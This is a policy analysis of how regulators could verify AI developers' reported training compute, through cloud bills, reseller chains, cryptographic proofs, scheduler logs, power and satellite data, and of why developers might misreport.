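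A developer could still lie in the ledger, for example by listing P2 as abandoned when the released model started from checkpoint 2, or by describing part of the final training as small experiments. The regulator can make this harder by requiring the developer to submit each fingerprint when the job ends. The developer would then have to plan its false history during training, instead of writing one after the regulator asks. The regulator should also calculate the released model's fingerprint itself. Anybody can do this for a model with public weights, but the regulator would need access to the weights of a closed model.

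Software for keeping such records exists, though it was designed mostly for other purposes. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes signed statements that tie a model's fingerprint to its training code, data versions, start and end times, and a checksum of the training logs. The compute entry in these statements covers chip type and software versions but not accelerator-hours, which a regulator would have to add.

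*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that links its entries in a chain of hashes, from the initial parameters to the final model, so that an auditor can detect later changes to the record. The paper acknowledges that this does not show that the developer carried out the training correctly.

A training record is more useful if someone other than the developer creates it. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a platform that runs a developer's training job and records and signs the inputs and outputs. A cloud provider could offer something similar, but it would have to see far more of the job than it does when it only rents out chips. The prototype handles only tables and images, and its tasks are much simpler than training a large language model.

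### Proving that the training happened

A more demanding check is to repeat some of the training, an idea that *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) traces to research on "proof-of-learning". The developer saves intermediate checkpoints and records the data used at each step. A verifier then reruns selected steps to see whether they lead from one checkpoint to the next. Rerunning a thousandth of the pre-training in the example would take about 5,600 accelerator-hours, or roughly $11,000 at $2 an hour, plus the cost of setting up the rerun securely.

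If the checks are reliable and the chain goes back to random parameters, they also establish a lower limit on training compute, which a cloud bill can't do. If a developer left out a stage, there would be a jump between checkpoints that the declared training doesn't explain. But the chain covers only the steps that updated the model. It wouldn't show how much compute the developer had used to run a teacher model or generate other training data, so it fits Erben and colleagues' rule better than the Commission's.

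Replay has practical problems too. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding differences may keep an honest rerun from ending at exactly the same parameters. The verifier has to allow some difference, which a cheating developer might exploit. According to *OVIG* (2026), many replay checks reduce a whole stretch of training to a single measure of the distance between endpoints. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an open research problem. The verifier would also need the developer's data, code and checkpoints, and probably a separate cluster that both sides trust.

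Developers could avoid handing over those secrets by using zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In principle, a developer could prove how much compute its training used without showing anyone the model or data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes this as a longer-term goal that researchers have only begun to formalise and prototype. *Training Witnesses* (September 2026) still described such training certificates as restricted to tiny models. It proposes faster fingerprints for every training step, mainly to show which data a developer did or didn't use.

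The most relevant design for compute thresholds comes from Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. It would work like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes fingerprints of its data, initial parameters and training procedure, along with a limit on total compute.
2. During training, it publishes fingerprints of intermediate calculations, while a device on the cluster's network independently records the traffic between nodes.
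3. An auditor picks steps at random, and the developer reruns them and proves that they match the published fingerprints.
4. Each proof includes a running total of operations and is invalid if the total exceeds the limit.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add about 2–10% to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, mostly from making the chips produce identical results every time. They think a deployable prototype is possible within about 36 months, but they list 13 unsolved problems. For example, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with even a million parameters at the level of detail they need. They acknowledge that failing to solve this problem could force them to redesign the whole system.

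The design also doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. In the earlier example, it could at best verify the pre-training at provider A, but not the reinforcement learning at provider B that takes the model over the threshold.

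## Finding the developer behind resellers, subleases and marketplaces

The customer on a cloud bill is not always the company that trains the model. A developer can rent from a reseller, from a cloud company that leases its chips from another provider, or through a contractor. The company that operates the hardware may then never learn the developer's name, even though it accurately records the hours used.

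### What each company in the chain knows

In guidance on authorising data centres, the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that different parties may own the building, guard it, own the computing equipment, secure the systems and use the computing power. Each of them sees a different part of the job:

| Party | What it usually knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre owner | Its tenant, and how much power it supplies | Who uses the chips |
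| Chip owner | How many chips it has, of what type, and who leases them | How many hours the chips were in use |
| Cloud operator | Which machines it allocated, for how long, and how they performed | Whether its customer resold them |
| Reseller | Its customer's name, payments and hours | Whether that customer is acting for somebody else |
| User | The job, the data and the checkpoints | Who owns the chips or the building |

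One company can fill several of these roles, and the largest cloud companies often fill all but the last. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, point out that a chip exporter's oversight ends with the first sale, while a cloud provider can keep checking who its customer is and how much computing it uses. But the provider can do this only for its direct customers. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. If so, the chips' sales records would lead to Singapore, and a regulator would need Megaspeed's own records to identify the companies using them.

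### From CoreWeave to Google to OpenAI

Reuters reported in June 2025, citing people familiar with the deal, that the cloud company CoreWeave would supply computing capacity to Google, which would sell it on to OpenAI. CoreWeave also rented data-centre space from other companies, such as Core Scientific, so the chain could involve at least four companies. Reuters linked the deal to demand for services like ChatGPT, so much of the capacity may have gone to answering users instead of training.

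CoreWeave's bill for this capacity would list Google as the customer. Google also trains its own models, so a regulator who checked only the bill might attribute OpenAI's hours to Gemini. Asking CoreWeave about OpenAI wouldn't solve the problem, because OpenAI had signed its own contract with CoreWeave three months earlier, worth up to $11.9 billion. CoreWeave could honestly list the hours under that contract and leave out the ones it sold through Google, and the regulator would have no obvious reason to think any were missing.

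This arrangement is not unusual for CoreWeave. Microsoft, which develops its own models and also supplied computing power to OpenAI, accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024.

### How the same hours get counted twice

Suppose a small cloud company leases 3,500 H100s to a large one for 70 days, and the large one rents them all to a developer. The chips provide 5.88 million accelerator-hours. If the developer trains one model throughout at 40% utilisation, it uses 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. What the regulator concludes depends on whose records it uses:

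| Records used | Hours attributed to the developer | Hours attributed to the large cloud company | Developer's apparent compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cloud company only | 0 | 5.88 million | 0 |
| Large cloud company only | 5.88 million | 0 | 8.4 × 10^24 |
| Both, added together by run code | 11.76 million | 0 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Both, with the lease between them identified | 5.88 million | 0 | 8.4 × 10^24 |

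The third row wrongly puts the model above the threshold. A run code normally helps a regulator collect the parts of a split job, but here it makes this mistake more likely because both sellers would attach the same code to the same chips.

To avoid this, each seller should report the hours it sold, the hours it bought from other companies, and the site of the hardware. This also works when a company resells only part of what it leases. If the large cloud company rented 2,500 of the chips to the developer and kept 1,000 for its own research, the developer would have 4.2 million hours and the cloud company 1.68 million. The small company's bill would show only the 5.88 million total.

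### Marketplaces with many small hosts

A GPU marketplace matches people who want to rent AI chips with owners who have spare ones. Hosts on Vast.ai, for example, range from individuals with a few gaming cards to professional data centres. Rentals can last hours instead of months. A customer may need little more than an email address and a way to pay, and some marketplaces accept cryptocurrency.

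Marketplace hosts can provide little evidence of a large run because each sees only its own machines and may know its customer only as an account number. The marketplace can add up the hours for each account, so a regulator should start there. But a developer could open several accounts or use several marketplaces. Double counting can happen here too, if a cloud provider lists its spare chips on a marketplace and both companies report the rental.

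The 6.9 million H100-hours needed for 10^25 FLOP would occupy about 600 eight-chip machines for 60 days. At $2 per H100-hour this would cost $14 million, so price is not the main obstacle. If the average rental lasted a week, the developer would need to arrange about 5,100 rentals and keep replacing machines that dropped out. If it used RTX 4090 gaming cards instead, it would need roughly 29,000 of them, because each has about a sixth of an H100's peak speed. Slow connections between hosts would probably lower utilisation and raise all these numbers.

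No public run has come close to this. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth as much compute, and its participants were expected to have much more powerful machines than an individual host with a few gaming cards. Marketplaces of small hosts therefore don't yet seem a realistic way to supply a whole run near the EU threshold, but that could change within a year or two if internet-based training keeps growing at its recent pace.

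They could more plausibly supply the last part of a run. A developer that had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP elsewhere would need only another 10^24 to reach the threshold. That would take about 60 eight-chip machines running for 60 days at 40% utilisation, or about 240 at 10%, which might be more realistic for generating training data. Machines generating data wouldn't need fast links to one another.

Some marketplaces sell time on whole clusters with fast internal networks, and these are closer to ordinary resellers. San Francisco Compute lets buyers resell time they no longer need, so the company named on the original order may not be the one that used the chips.

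### Reports that pass through the reseller

Under Executive Order 14110, US cloud providers would have had to stop a foreign reseller from offering their services unless it reported to them every foreign customer that used those services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The providers would have passed these reports to the Commerce Department. A cross-check could then have used the name of the reseller's customer instead of the reseller's.

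The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 proposal would not have helped trace the chain from CoreWeave to OpenAI, because all the companies in it are American. An American developer could also have rented through a foreign reseller without appearing in a report, since the reseller would have had to report only foreign customers. Longer chains might have escaped reporting too. The proposal describes a foreign reseller as somebody with an account at a US provider, so a second reseller that bought from the first might not have qualified, although the proposal's formal definition is looser.

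The proposal, which never took effect, would have given providers several ways to keep resellers in line:

- Foreign resellers would have needed their own customer identification programmes, and the US provider would have had to give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request.
- A provider with evidence that a foreign reseller had no working programme would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.
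- US resellers would have counted as providers themselves, with the same duties towards their own customers.
- In its annual certification, a provider would have stated how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer's identity and what it did about each case.

The 30-day rule is the strongest of these measures because a reseller can't operate without supply. But the provider would first have needed evidence of a failure, and it had an incentive not to look hard for it because it could lose a good customer. The number of failed checks in the certification would have given a regulator a rough idea of how far to trust the names. None of these measures would have recorded accelerator-hours at each link in the resale chain, so the regulator still couldn't have matched the reseller's purchases to its sales.

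### Looking behind the name on the account

A reseller might correctly name a customer that turns out to be a shell company. The January 2024 proposal would therefore have required providers to identify each account's beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the customer or own at least 25% of it. Providers would also have had to verify the identities of foreign beneficial owners.

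This works well for a company with one dominant owner, but less well for a joint venture with five equal partners. Each owns only 20%, so the provider would have to work out whether any of them had "substantial control", a term the Bureau asked for comments on how to define. A developer with many investors may also have no 25% owner. The test is also designed to identify individuals, while a regulator checking compute usually wants to know which company is behind an account.

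The November 2026 export rule on access from Macau and arms-embargoed countries instead identifies customer companies by where their ultimate parent is headquartered, so renting through a Singaporean subsidiary doesn't change a Chinese developer's status. The rule covers both direct and indirect access. According to Morrison Foerster, it can also bind a company that holds the chips but had no part in the original sale. A separate January rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users who are based in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China and Russia.

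For a cross-check, an authority could borrow the ultimate-parent test by asking both developers and cloud providers to name the parent, then grouping affiliates that rent under different names. But the export rule as written produces this information only for companies linked to the listed countries. A joint venture can also be hard to assign to a parent if no partner clearly controls it.

Ownership tests are weakest against contractors. Suppose a developer pays an independent engineering firm to do its model's reinforcement learning, and the firm rents the chips in its own name. The developer owns no part of the firm, so even a perfect search of the firm's owners would not find the developer. The export rule partly deals with this by covering computing power supplied "to or for" a listed company. The Bureau of Industry and Security took a similar approach in its *AI Diffusion Rule*, which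 the government never enforced, by warning cloud providers to watch for training done for companies with certain parents. In both cases the provider has to know, or have reason to know, whom the contractor is working for.

Egan and Heim (2023) come closer to asking that question directly in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their scheme would apply to domestic and foreign customers above a compute threshold. Providers would identify a customer's directors and beneficial owners, record the general purpose of the computing and, where relevant, look into subleases. They would then watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose, such as training by a customer that had said it would only run finished models. Providers would have to report "high-risk" customers, which could include those with an unclear source of funding.

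The provider might expose the contractor by asking where it got the money for several thousand chips. Egan and Heim acknowledge that a stated purpose is hard to verify, and a contractor could truthfully describe its job as "training a language model" without mentioning the client. They also suggested an initial threshold of about the compute used for GPT-4, and a developer might keep each contractor below it by splitting a run among several.

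Egan and Heim modelled the scheme on banking, where shell companies have also hidden who the real customer is. They pointed to a new US requirement for companies to report their beneficial owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. A cloud provider would therefore have to rely more on what an American customer told it. The duties also need enforcement. US banks largely ignored their reporting requirements from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

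### Cost, privacy and competition

Cloud providers told Commerce that identity checks would be expensive. Commerce estimated that its proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 US companies. The upper figure includes every US telecommunications reseller. About 99% of these resellers are small, though most probably don't resell cloud services. Commerce responded by letting US resellers adopt their supplier's identification programme instead of writing their own. It expected a provider with foreign resellers to spend about three weeks of a manager's time explaining the rules to them, and between a day and a week each year processing their reports.

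Those estimates are uncertain because Commerce didn't know how many foreign resellers there were. It assumed that about half of US providers had at least one, and noted that the real numbers were the providers' business secrets. Egan and Heim would keep costs down by checking only customers with very large amounts of compute. This works well for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but less well for the EU's threshold, which many more customers could reach.

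On privacy, Egan and Heim reply that providers already know how many chip-hours and what type of cluster a customer ordered, so they wouldn't need to inspect its code or data. Commerce also dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers after objections. Resellers have a further reason to worry, because under the executive order they would have given the names of some customers to their supplier, which might want to sell to those customers directly. Sending the names straight to the regulator would avoid this.

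US antitrust law may restrict rival cloud providers from sharing information about their customers. Heim and Egan suggest that providers report only to the government, or use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds the entries two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Two providers could then learn only that they share a customer near the threshold. This would help with a developer that rents from both under its own name, but not with one that rents from the second provider through a reseller, because that provider's list would show the reseller instead.

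Heim and Egan recommend international alignment and narrow controls because customers might otherwise move to foreign clouds. Asking who used the chips should drive away fewer customers than refusing service, though a customer that wants to stay hidden may still leave.

### Following the chain to the job

A regulator can trace the hours without knowing the whole chain in advance, by asking each company only about its own supplier and customer:

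1. Ask the first seller for the site, chip type, dates and accelerator-hours of each large rental, and whether it owned the chips or leased them from someone else.
2. Ask for the direct customer's legal name and ultimate parent, and whether that customer resells computing power.
3. If it does, put the same questions to the customer. Continue until a company states that it used the chips itself.
4. Ask that company whether it was working for anyone else. Find out who chose the data and settings, who could stop the job, who paid for it and who received the final checkpoint.
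5. At each link, check that the hours a company owned or bought equal the hours it sold, used or left idle.
6. Count the hours once, for the company that controlled the job, and only then add them to its other jobs.

In the chain that Reuters described, CoreWeave would name Google, Google would name OpenAI, and OpenAI would confirm whether it had used the capacity itself. For the engineering firm, the fourth step matters most. If the developer specified the work and received the checkpoint, the hours belong in the developer's total, even if the firm ran the whole job. Similarly, the EU AI Act's definition of a model's provider includes a company that has the model developed for it.

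Neither US nor EU law currently requires every seller to answer these questions. If a reseller refuses, the regulator should record its hours as unattributed instead of assigning them to the reseller or to the most likely developer. The regulator can then ask each suspected developer whether it bought computing power from that reseller, directly or through a contractor. In the EU, a developer that gives a false answer to a formal request risks a fine, even if the Commission cannot compel the reseller to answer.

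## Checking developers that own their clusters

A developer that trains on its own chips gets no cloud bill. It still has usage records, because it has to assign machines to teams and detect failures, but it creates and keeps those records itself. A regulator that checks the developer's compute figure against them is therefore comparing two sources from the same company.

The problem is much the same when a developer belongs to a cloud company. Google's cloud staff could report how many chips Google DeepMind used to train a Gemini model, but they work for the company whose figure the regulator wants to check. Erben and colleagues accept that cloud data may be less valuable in such cases. It still has some value because operations staff log chip use during a run for their own purposes, and falsifying months of those logs is harder than reporting a false total at the end.

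### Who owns the hardware

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. It measures this in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same combined peak 8-bit speed.

| Developer | Main source of hardware | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Rented, mostly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
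| Google DeepMind | Its parent, Google | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | Rented, mostly from Amazon and Google | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Its parent, Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | Its parent, SpaceX | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimates cover research and answering users as well as training. By these estimates, the three developers that rely mainly on their own group's hardware accounted for just over half of the total. A cross-check based on cloud bills would therefore work for OpenAI and Anthropic but would mostly miss the other three.

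The ranges show that an integrated company can be harder to assess than a plain owner. The top of SpaceXAI's range is only about 1.3 times the bottom, compared with 2.5 times for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI explains that Google's chips serve DeepMind, other Google products and outside cloud customers, so knowing how many chips Google owns is not enough to determine how much computing power DeepMind used.

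These arrangements are also changing. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic began renting computing capacity from SpaceX in 2026, so SpaceX now holds records on a rival's training, but no outside provider has records that could confirm SpaceX's own. Anthropic was also planning to buy a large number of Google's chips, and cloud billing records would not cover the work it moved to them.

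### Clusters too small to report

Without an outside record of each training run, a regulator could at least ask who has a cluster large enough to do the training. Executive Order 14110 took this approach, with a reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak or about 50,000 at their 8-bit peak. The order did not specify which precision to use.

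The threshold was too high to cover every cluster that could train a regulated model. The table assumes 16-bit training at 40% utilisation:

| H100s in the cluster | Reportable under the order? | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Roughly at the threshold | 3 days | 29 days |
| 50,000 | Only if measured at 8-bit speed | 6 days | 58 days |
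| 10,000 | No | 29 days | 290 days |

A developer that owned 50,000 H100s could have trained a model above the order's compute threshold in two months without having to report the cluster. It would still have had to report the model, but that duty depended on the developer's own compute figure, which is what the regulator wants to check.

### One run in several buildings

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) counted only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter". It did not define a data centre, so it was unclear whether several buildings on one campus would count together. Three separate sites with 40,000 H100s each would all have been below the threshold at 16-bit speed. An owner who could use all three for the same training run at 40% utilisation would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 24 days.

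Developers were already training across sites around the time of the order. The head of Google Cloud told the trade publication DCD that Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model at the time, across multiple sites and multiple clusters within them. NVIDIA has since reported 96% scaling efficiency for training on thousands of chips in geographically separate data centres, which means splitting the work reduced training speed by only about 4%.

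Cloud companies now build data centres to work together on a single job. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes data centres in different states, joined by dedicated optical fibre, as "a network of sites supporting that one job".

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal left out the single-site condition but still required "data center networking" between the machines, according to the Federal Register. An owner could have argued that a cable between two states didn't meet that description. The November 2026 export rule handles this better by counting linked data centres together. For checking compute, adding up everything a company and its affiliates own and asking which sites can work together would be simpler still.

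### What a capacity report can rule out

A capacity report gives the regulator a list of companies that could have trained a large model, to compare with the list of companies that have reported one. The regulator can also use the report to catch claims that are too high. If a developer says it used 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days on a cluster of 4,000 H100s, it must have made a mistake or used other hardware, because those chips could perform only about 10^25 16-bit operations in that time even at peak speed.

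Ruling out a large run is harder. A cluster at the order's threshold could perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed, so a report of such a cluster cannot show that its owner stayed below that limit. The largest owners could reach it even sooner. SpaceXAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025 was enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about five days at 40% utilisation.

A regulator could clear only companies with too little hardware, and those companies would not have had to report. For the absence of a report to be informative, the capacity threshold would have to be much lower. The regulator could set it by dividing the compute threshold by the length of the longest run it considers plausible. For a 90-day run at full 16-bit speed, this gives about 13,000 H100s for the US threshold and 1,300 for the EU one, or half as many if the developer might train in 8-bit numbers. The capacity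 threshold would have to apply to a company's combined hardware, because otherwise a company could stay below it by having several small clusters. It would also cover many companies that have never trained a large model, so the first report should be short.

A cluster's capacity does not show what the developer used it for, however low the threshold is. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the company's linked sites can switch between pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data.

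### Chip sales and company accounts

A developer that owns its clusters doesn't control all the evidence about them, because it buys chips, connects buildings to the electricity grid, applies for permits and, if it is publicly traded, reports its spending to investors.

A chip seller's delivery records would show who bought how many chips, and when. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring sellers to disclose large transactions, which outsiders currently have to infer. Epoch AI, for example, starts with Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against the customers' capital spending.

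Checking chip sales records works less well for companies that design their own chips. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google has around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, about three quarters of it from Google's own chips, called TPUs. Nvidia's sales records would therefore miss most of Google's capacity, and a regulator would have to ask the companies that manufacture TPUs for Google. Even complete sales records would identify only the buyer, not the building where the chips are installed. Installation also takes time, and Epoch AI allows between about six weeks and six months from sale to use.

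Securities filings also provide evidence of spending, though it is often imprecise. Nvidia stated in its annual report that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI concludes that this was very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Such filings can show that someone is using a lot of hardware, but they seldom identify a particular site and almost never a training run.

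OpenAI's compute can also be estimated from both its electricity use and its spending. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, the two estimates are further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000. The two measures agree even less for Anthropic. A leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's cloud spending that year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have used cheaper chips or added most of its capacity late in the year, so a regulator shouldn't treat a gap of this size as evidence of a false report.

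### Power connections and satellite images

An electricity company knows how large a connection it has built and how much power passes through it, and its information is useful because it has no part in the training. It can't see what the power was for, though, and some data centres generate their own electricity on site. In the United States, air-quality permits help to account for on-site generation because they usually list gas turbines and backup generators. The capacity of the backup generators often matches the site's peak demand, but Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less reliable at the largest sites.

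Satellite images can show whether the company has built what the permits describe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats them as a useful independent source, because public lists of data centres vary in completeness and accuracy. Epoch AI looks for rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. It counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and uses that figure to estimate how much power the computers draw.

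The results are fairly good for buildings that suit the method. At a Google site in Omaha, an estimate based on seven cooling towers with two large fans each came to 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as a known number of chips, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. It expects 80% of its estimates of the power a site's computers draw to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. These comparisons may make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI adjusted its model using the same reference data.

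Estimating a data centre's power from its visible cooling equipment can produce large errors. Epoch AI once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at Microsoft's Wisconsin site and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a single building. The method also doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside.

Coverage is a bigger limitation than accuracy. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. In September it covered 86 sites. Data centres below 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing, but with Nvidia's more recent GB200 chips, a cluster at the executive order's threshold would need only about 84 megawatts for its computers. A cluster that could reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP in a month would need about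 8 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centres use.

Converting power into training compute adds more uncertainty. Suppose a satellite estimate gives 100 megawatts for a site's computers, and the true value is within a factor of 1.4. If the estimate is too high by that factor and the site holds H100s, it has about 49,000 of them. If the estimate is too low by that factor and the site holds GB200s, it has the equivalent of about 170,000 H100s. Sixty days of training at 40% utilisation would then produce between 1.0 × 10^26 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A regulator could conclude that the owner was able to exceed the US threshold and that a claim of 10^27 FLOP in that time was unlikely, but not that the owner trained anything. Even after a thorough analysis, Epoch AI sometimes doesn't know who is using a site.

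### Giving an auditor the scheduler logs

A developer's own job records are the closest substitute for a cloud bill. Large clusters use a scheduler, a program that assigns chips to jobs. Its logs typically list who started each job, which machines it ran on, and when it began and ended. An outside auditor could add up the hours in these logs much as a regulator adds up the hours on a bill.

Suppose a developer owns 20,000 H100s, which provide 43.2 million accelerator-hours over 90 days. The developer logs 6 million hours as the final training of a model, 30 million as other jobs and 7.2 million as idle time and repairs. At 40% utilisation, the training comes to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP. About another million hours would take it past the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The 7.2 million hours logged as idle time and repairs could hide about seven times that much unreported training.

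The auditor therefore has to test the categories that the developer says don't count. It could compare the "idle" periods with power readings from the same machines, and ask to see what the largest "experiments" produced. It should also count the machines, because a developer could run some of them outside the scheduler. If the auditor receives a copy of the logs every day, it can tell if the developer later rewrites them. The auditor could also interview the engineers who ran the jobs, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that interviews depend on how well the people involved can lie.

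All of this can be done with existing technology if auditors have access. Google, Meta and SpaceX have all agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House accord. Because these companies own so much of their hardware, it matters a great deal whether the standards due in January cover scheduler logs. An auditor that checks only a company's written procedures would learn little about how many hours a model took to train.

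When a developer owns its cluster, there is no independent cloud provider to confirm its figures, but the European Commission is in a better legal position than when the developer rents. The Commission can ask Google for records about Gemini because Google is the developer, and can fine it for a false answer. If the AI Office asks for access to hardware, an owner also can't reply that the data centre belongs to somebody else.

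### Measurements that the owner can't edit

An auditor who doesn't trust the logs would want measurements from equipment outside the developer's control. Researchers have proposed several kinds, but none was ready for routine use at the end of 2026:

| Method | What it could add | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Fast power meter for a whole site | Signs of a large synchronised training run | Tested in simulation |
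| Current sensor on a chip's power supply | Whether the chip's work fits the declaration | Tested on one chip in a laboratory |
| Recorder on a cluster's outside connection | A trusted record of data going in and out | Research design |
| Tamper-resistant logging in the chip | A count of operations | Needs years of development |

The power meter would be the easiest to add to an existing site. A large synchronised run makes the site's power rise and fall in a regular rhythm, often about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that detects this rhythm. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it identified at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, far more than billing requires. Other equipment with a similar rhythm can set it off, and nobody has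 yet tested this detector on measurements from a real data centre. It would also show only that a run was taking place, so the auditor would still have to work out the run's size.

Sensors on individual chips give more detail, but Kimpson's method sets its alarm using recordings that should contain only permitted work. In one test, adding about 90 seconds of training to roughly half an hour of these recordings made the system completely miss one form of hidden training. An owner would have plenty of opportunity to do this unless the auditor supervised the recordings. The experiments were also limited to a single H200 and a very small model.

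A recorder on the cluster's connection to the outside world would remove the need to fit a device to every chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic on this connection so that the operator can't alter the records. The design doesn't address undeclared hardware, so a regulator would still need satellite images or delivery records to find a second cluster.

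Logging inside the chip would come closest to the measurement required for a compute threshold, because the chip could count its own operations. H100s already have counters that do this. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point but the weakest against a determined owner, because engineers designed them for finding faults and software can access them. Stronger designs would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, or seal the chip in an enclosure with a separate monitoring processor. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that no system yet uses secure hardware to verify a training process at the scale of frontier runs.

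Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If chipmakers had started in December 2026, enough would be in use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Developers would still own many older chips without the feature. For the models they are training now, a regulator would have to rely on scheduler logs, power readings and people willing to explain them.

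## Why developers and cloud providers might misreport

Scheduler logs, signed statements and supplier lists all come from companies with a stake in the result. A developer near a compute threshold usually benefits from reporting a low figure, but some developers have reasons to report a high one. Cloud providers' interests don't always match those of their customers.

### Reasons to report low or high

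A developer whose model took slightly more than 10^25 FLOP has the clearest motive to underreport. By reporting 9 × 10^24, it would avoid the EU AI Act's extra duties for as long as the model is on the market. Even a temporary understatement could help, since the developer could release the model and correct the figure months later, when a newer model has replaced it. Erben and colleagues also warn that a developer might not declare a large model at all, and so avoid every duty in the Act, not only the extra ones.

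Secrecy is a weaker motive for lying. A rival with a full breakdown of chips, hours and utilisation could estimate a model's size and how efficiently its developer trains, but a developer worried about this can give rounded figures or ask for confidentiality. Developers have more reason to lie to gain a reputation for cheap training, which suggests to customers and investors that they can do more with fewer resources.

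Other companies would rather their training runs look large. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* argues that the heads of American AI companies funded by venture capital benefit from citing the largest plausible training cost. They make these claims in public statements, not in filings, but the claims still help a regulator, because a developer that has told investors about an enormous training run will find it awkward to report a small one to the Commission.

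A threshold that moves with the industry would give developers another reason to exaggerate their training compute. Erben and colleagues consider setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, and note that leading developers could then influence it through what they disclose. A developer that inflated the reported compute of its biggest run could raise the threshold above the compute used for its other models. The EU's threshold is currently a fixed number, so it doesn't create this incentive.

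### When a false figure would pay

A developer that cares only about money will misreport if

B > p × F

B is what the developer saves by misreporting, p is the probability that the authority detects and proves it, and F is the penalty. In the EU, F can be up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for developers with turnover below €500 million. The table shows how high p must be to deter a developer that expects the maximum fine. The savings in the table are invented because nobody has published a reliable figure for what the duties cost.

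| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Detection needed if lying saves €5 million | Detection needed if lying saves €50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €15 million | 33% | Even certain detection isn't enough |
| €2 billion | €60 million | 8% | 83% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | 0.8% | 8% |

The fine is a strong deterrent for the largest developers, but their models are mostly so far above 10^25 FLOP that they have little to hide. It is a much weaker deterrent for a small developer near the threshold. The Commission must also consider how serious an offence was and how long it lasted, so the fine for a first offence might be well below the maximum. However, the formula leaves out the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model, which could cost a developer more than the fine.

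Small lies are also harder to detect than large ones. A developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 has hidden 18% of its compute, which is less than the 30% error the Commission tolerates in an honest estimate. To punish it, the Commission would probably need evidence that the developer knew the better figure. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 and reported 9 × 10^24 would have to explain away more than four-fifths of its training hours. Developers are therefore more likely to underreport when their compute is only slightly above the threshold.

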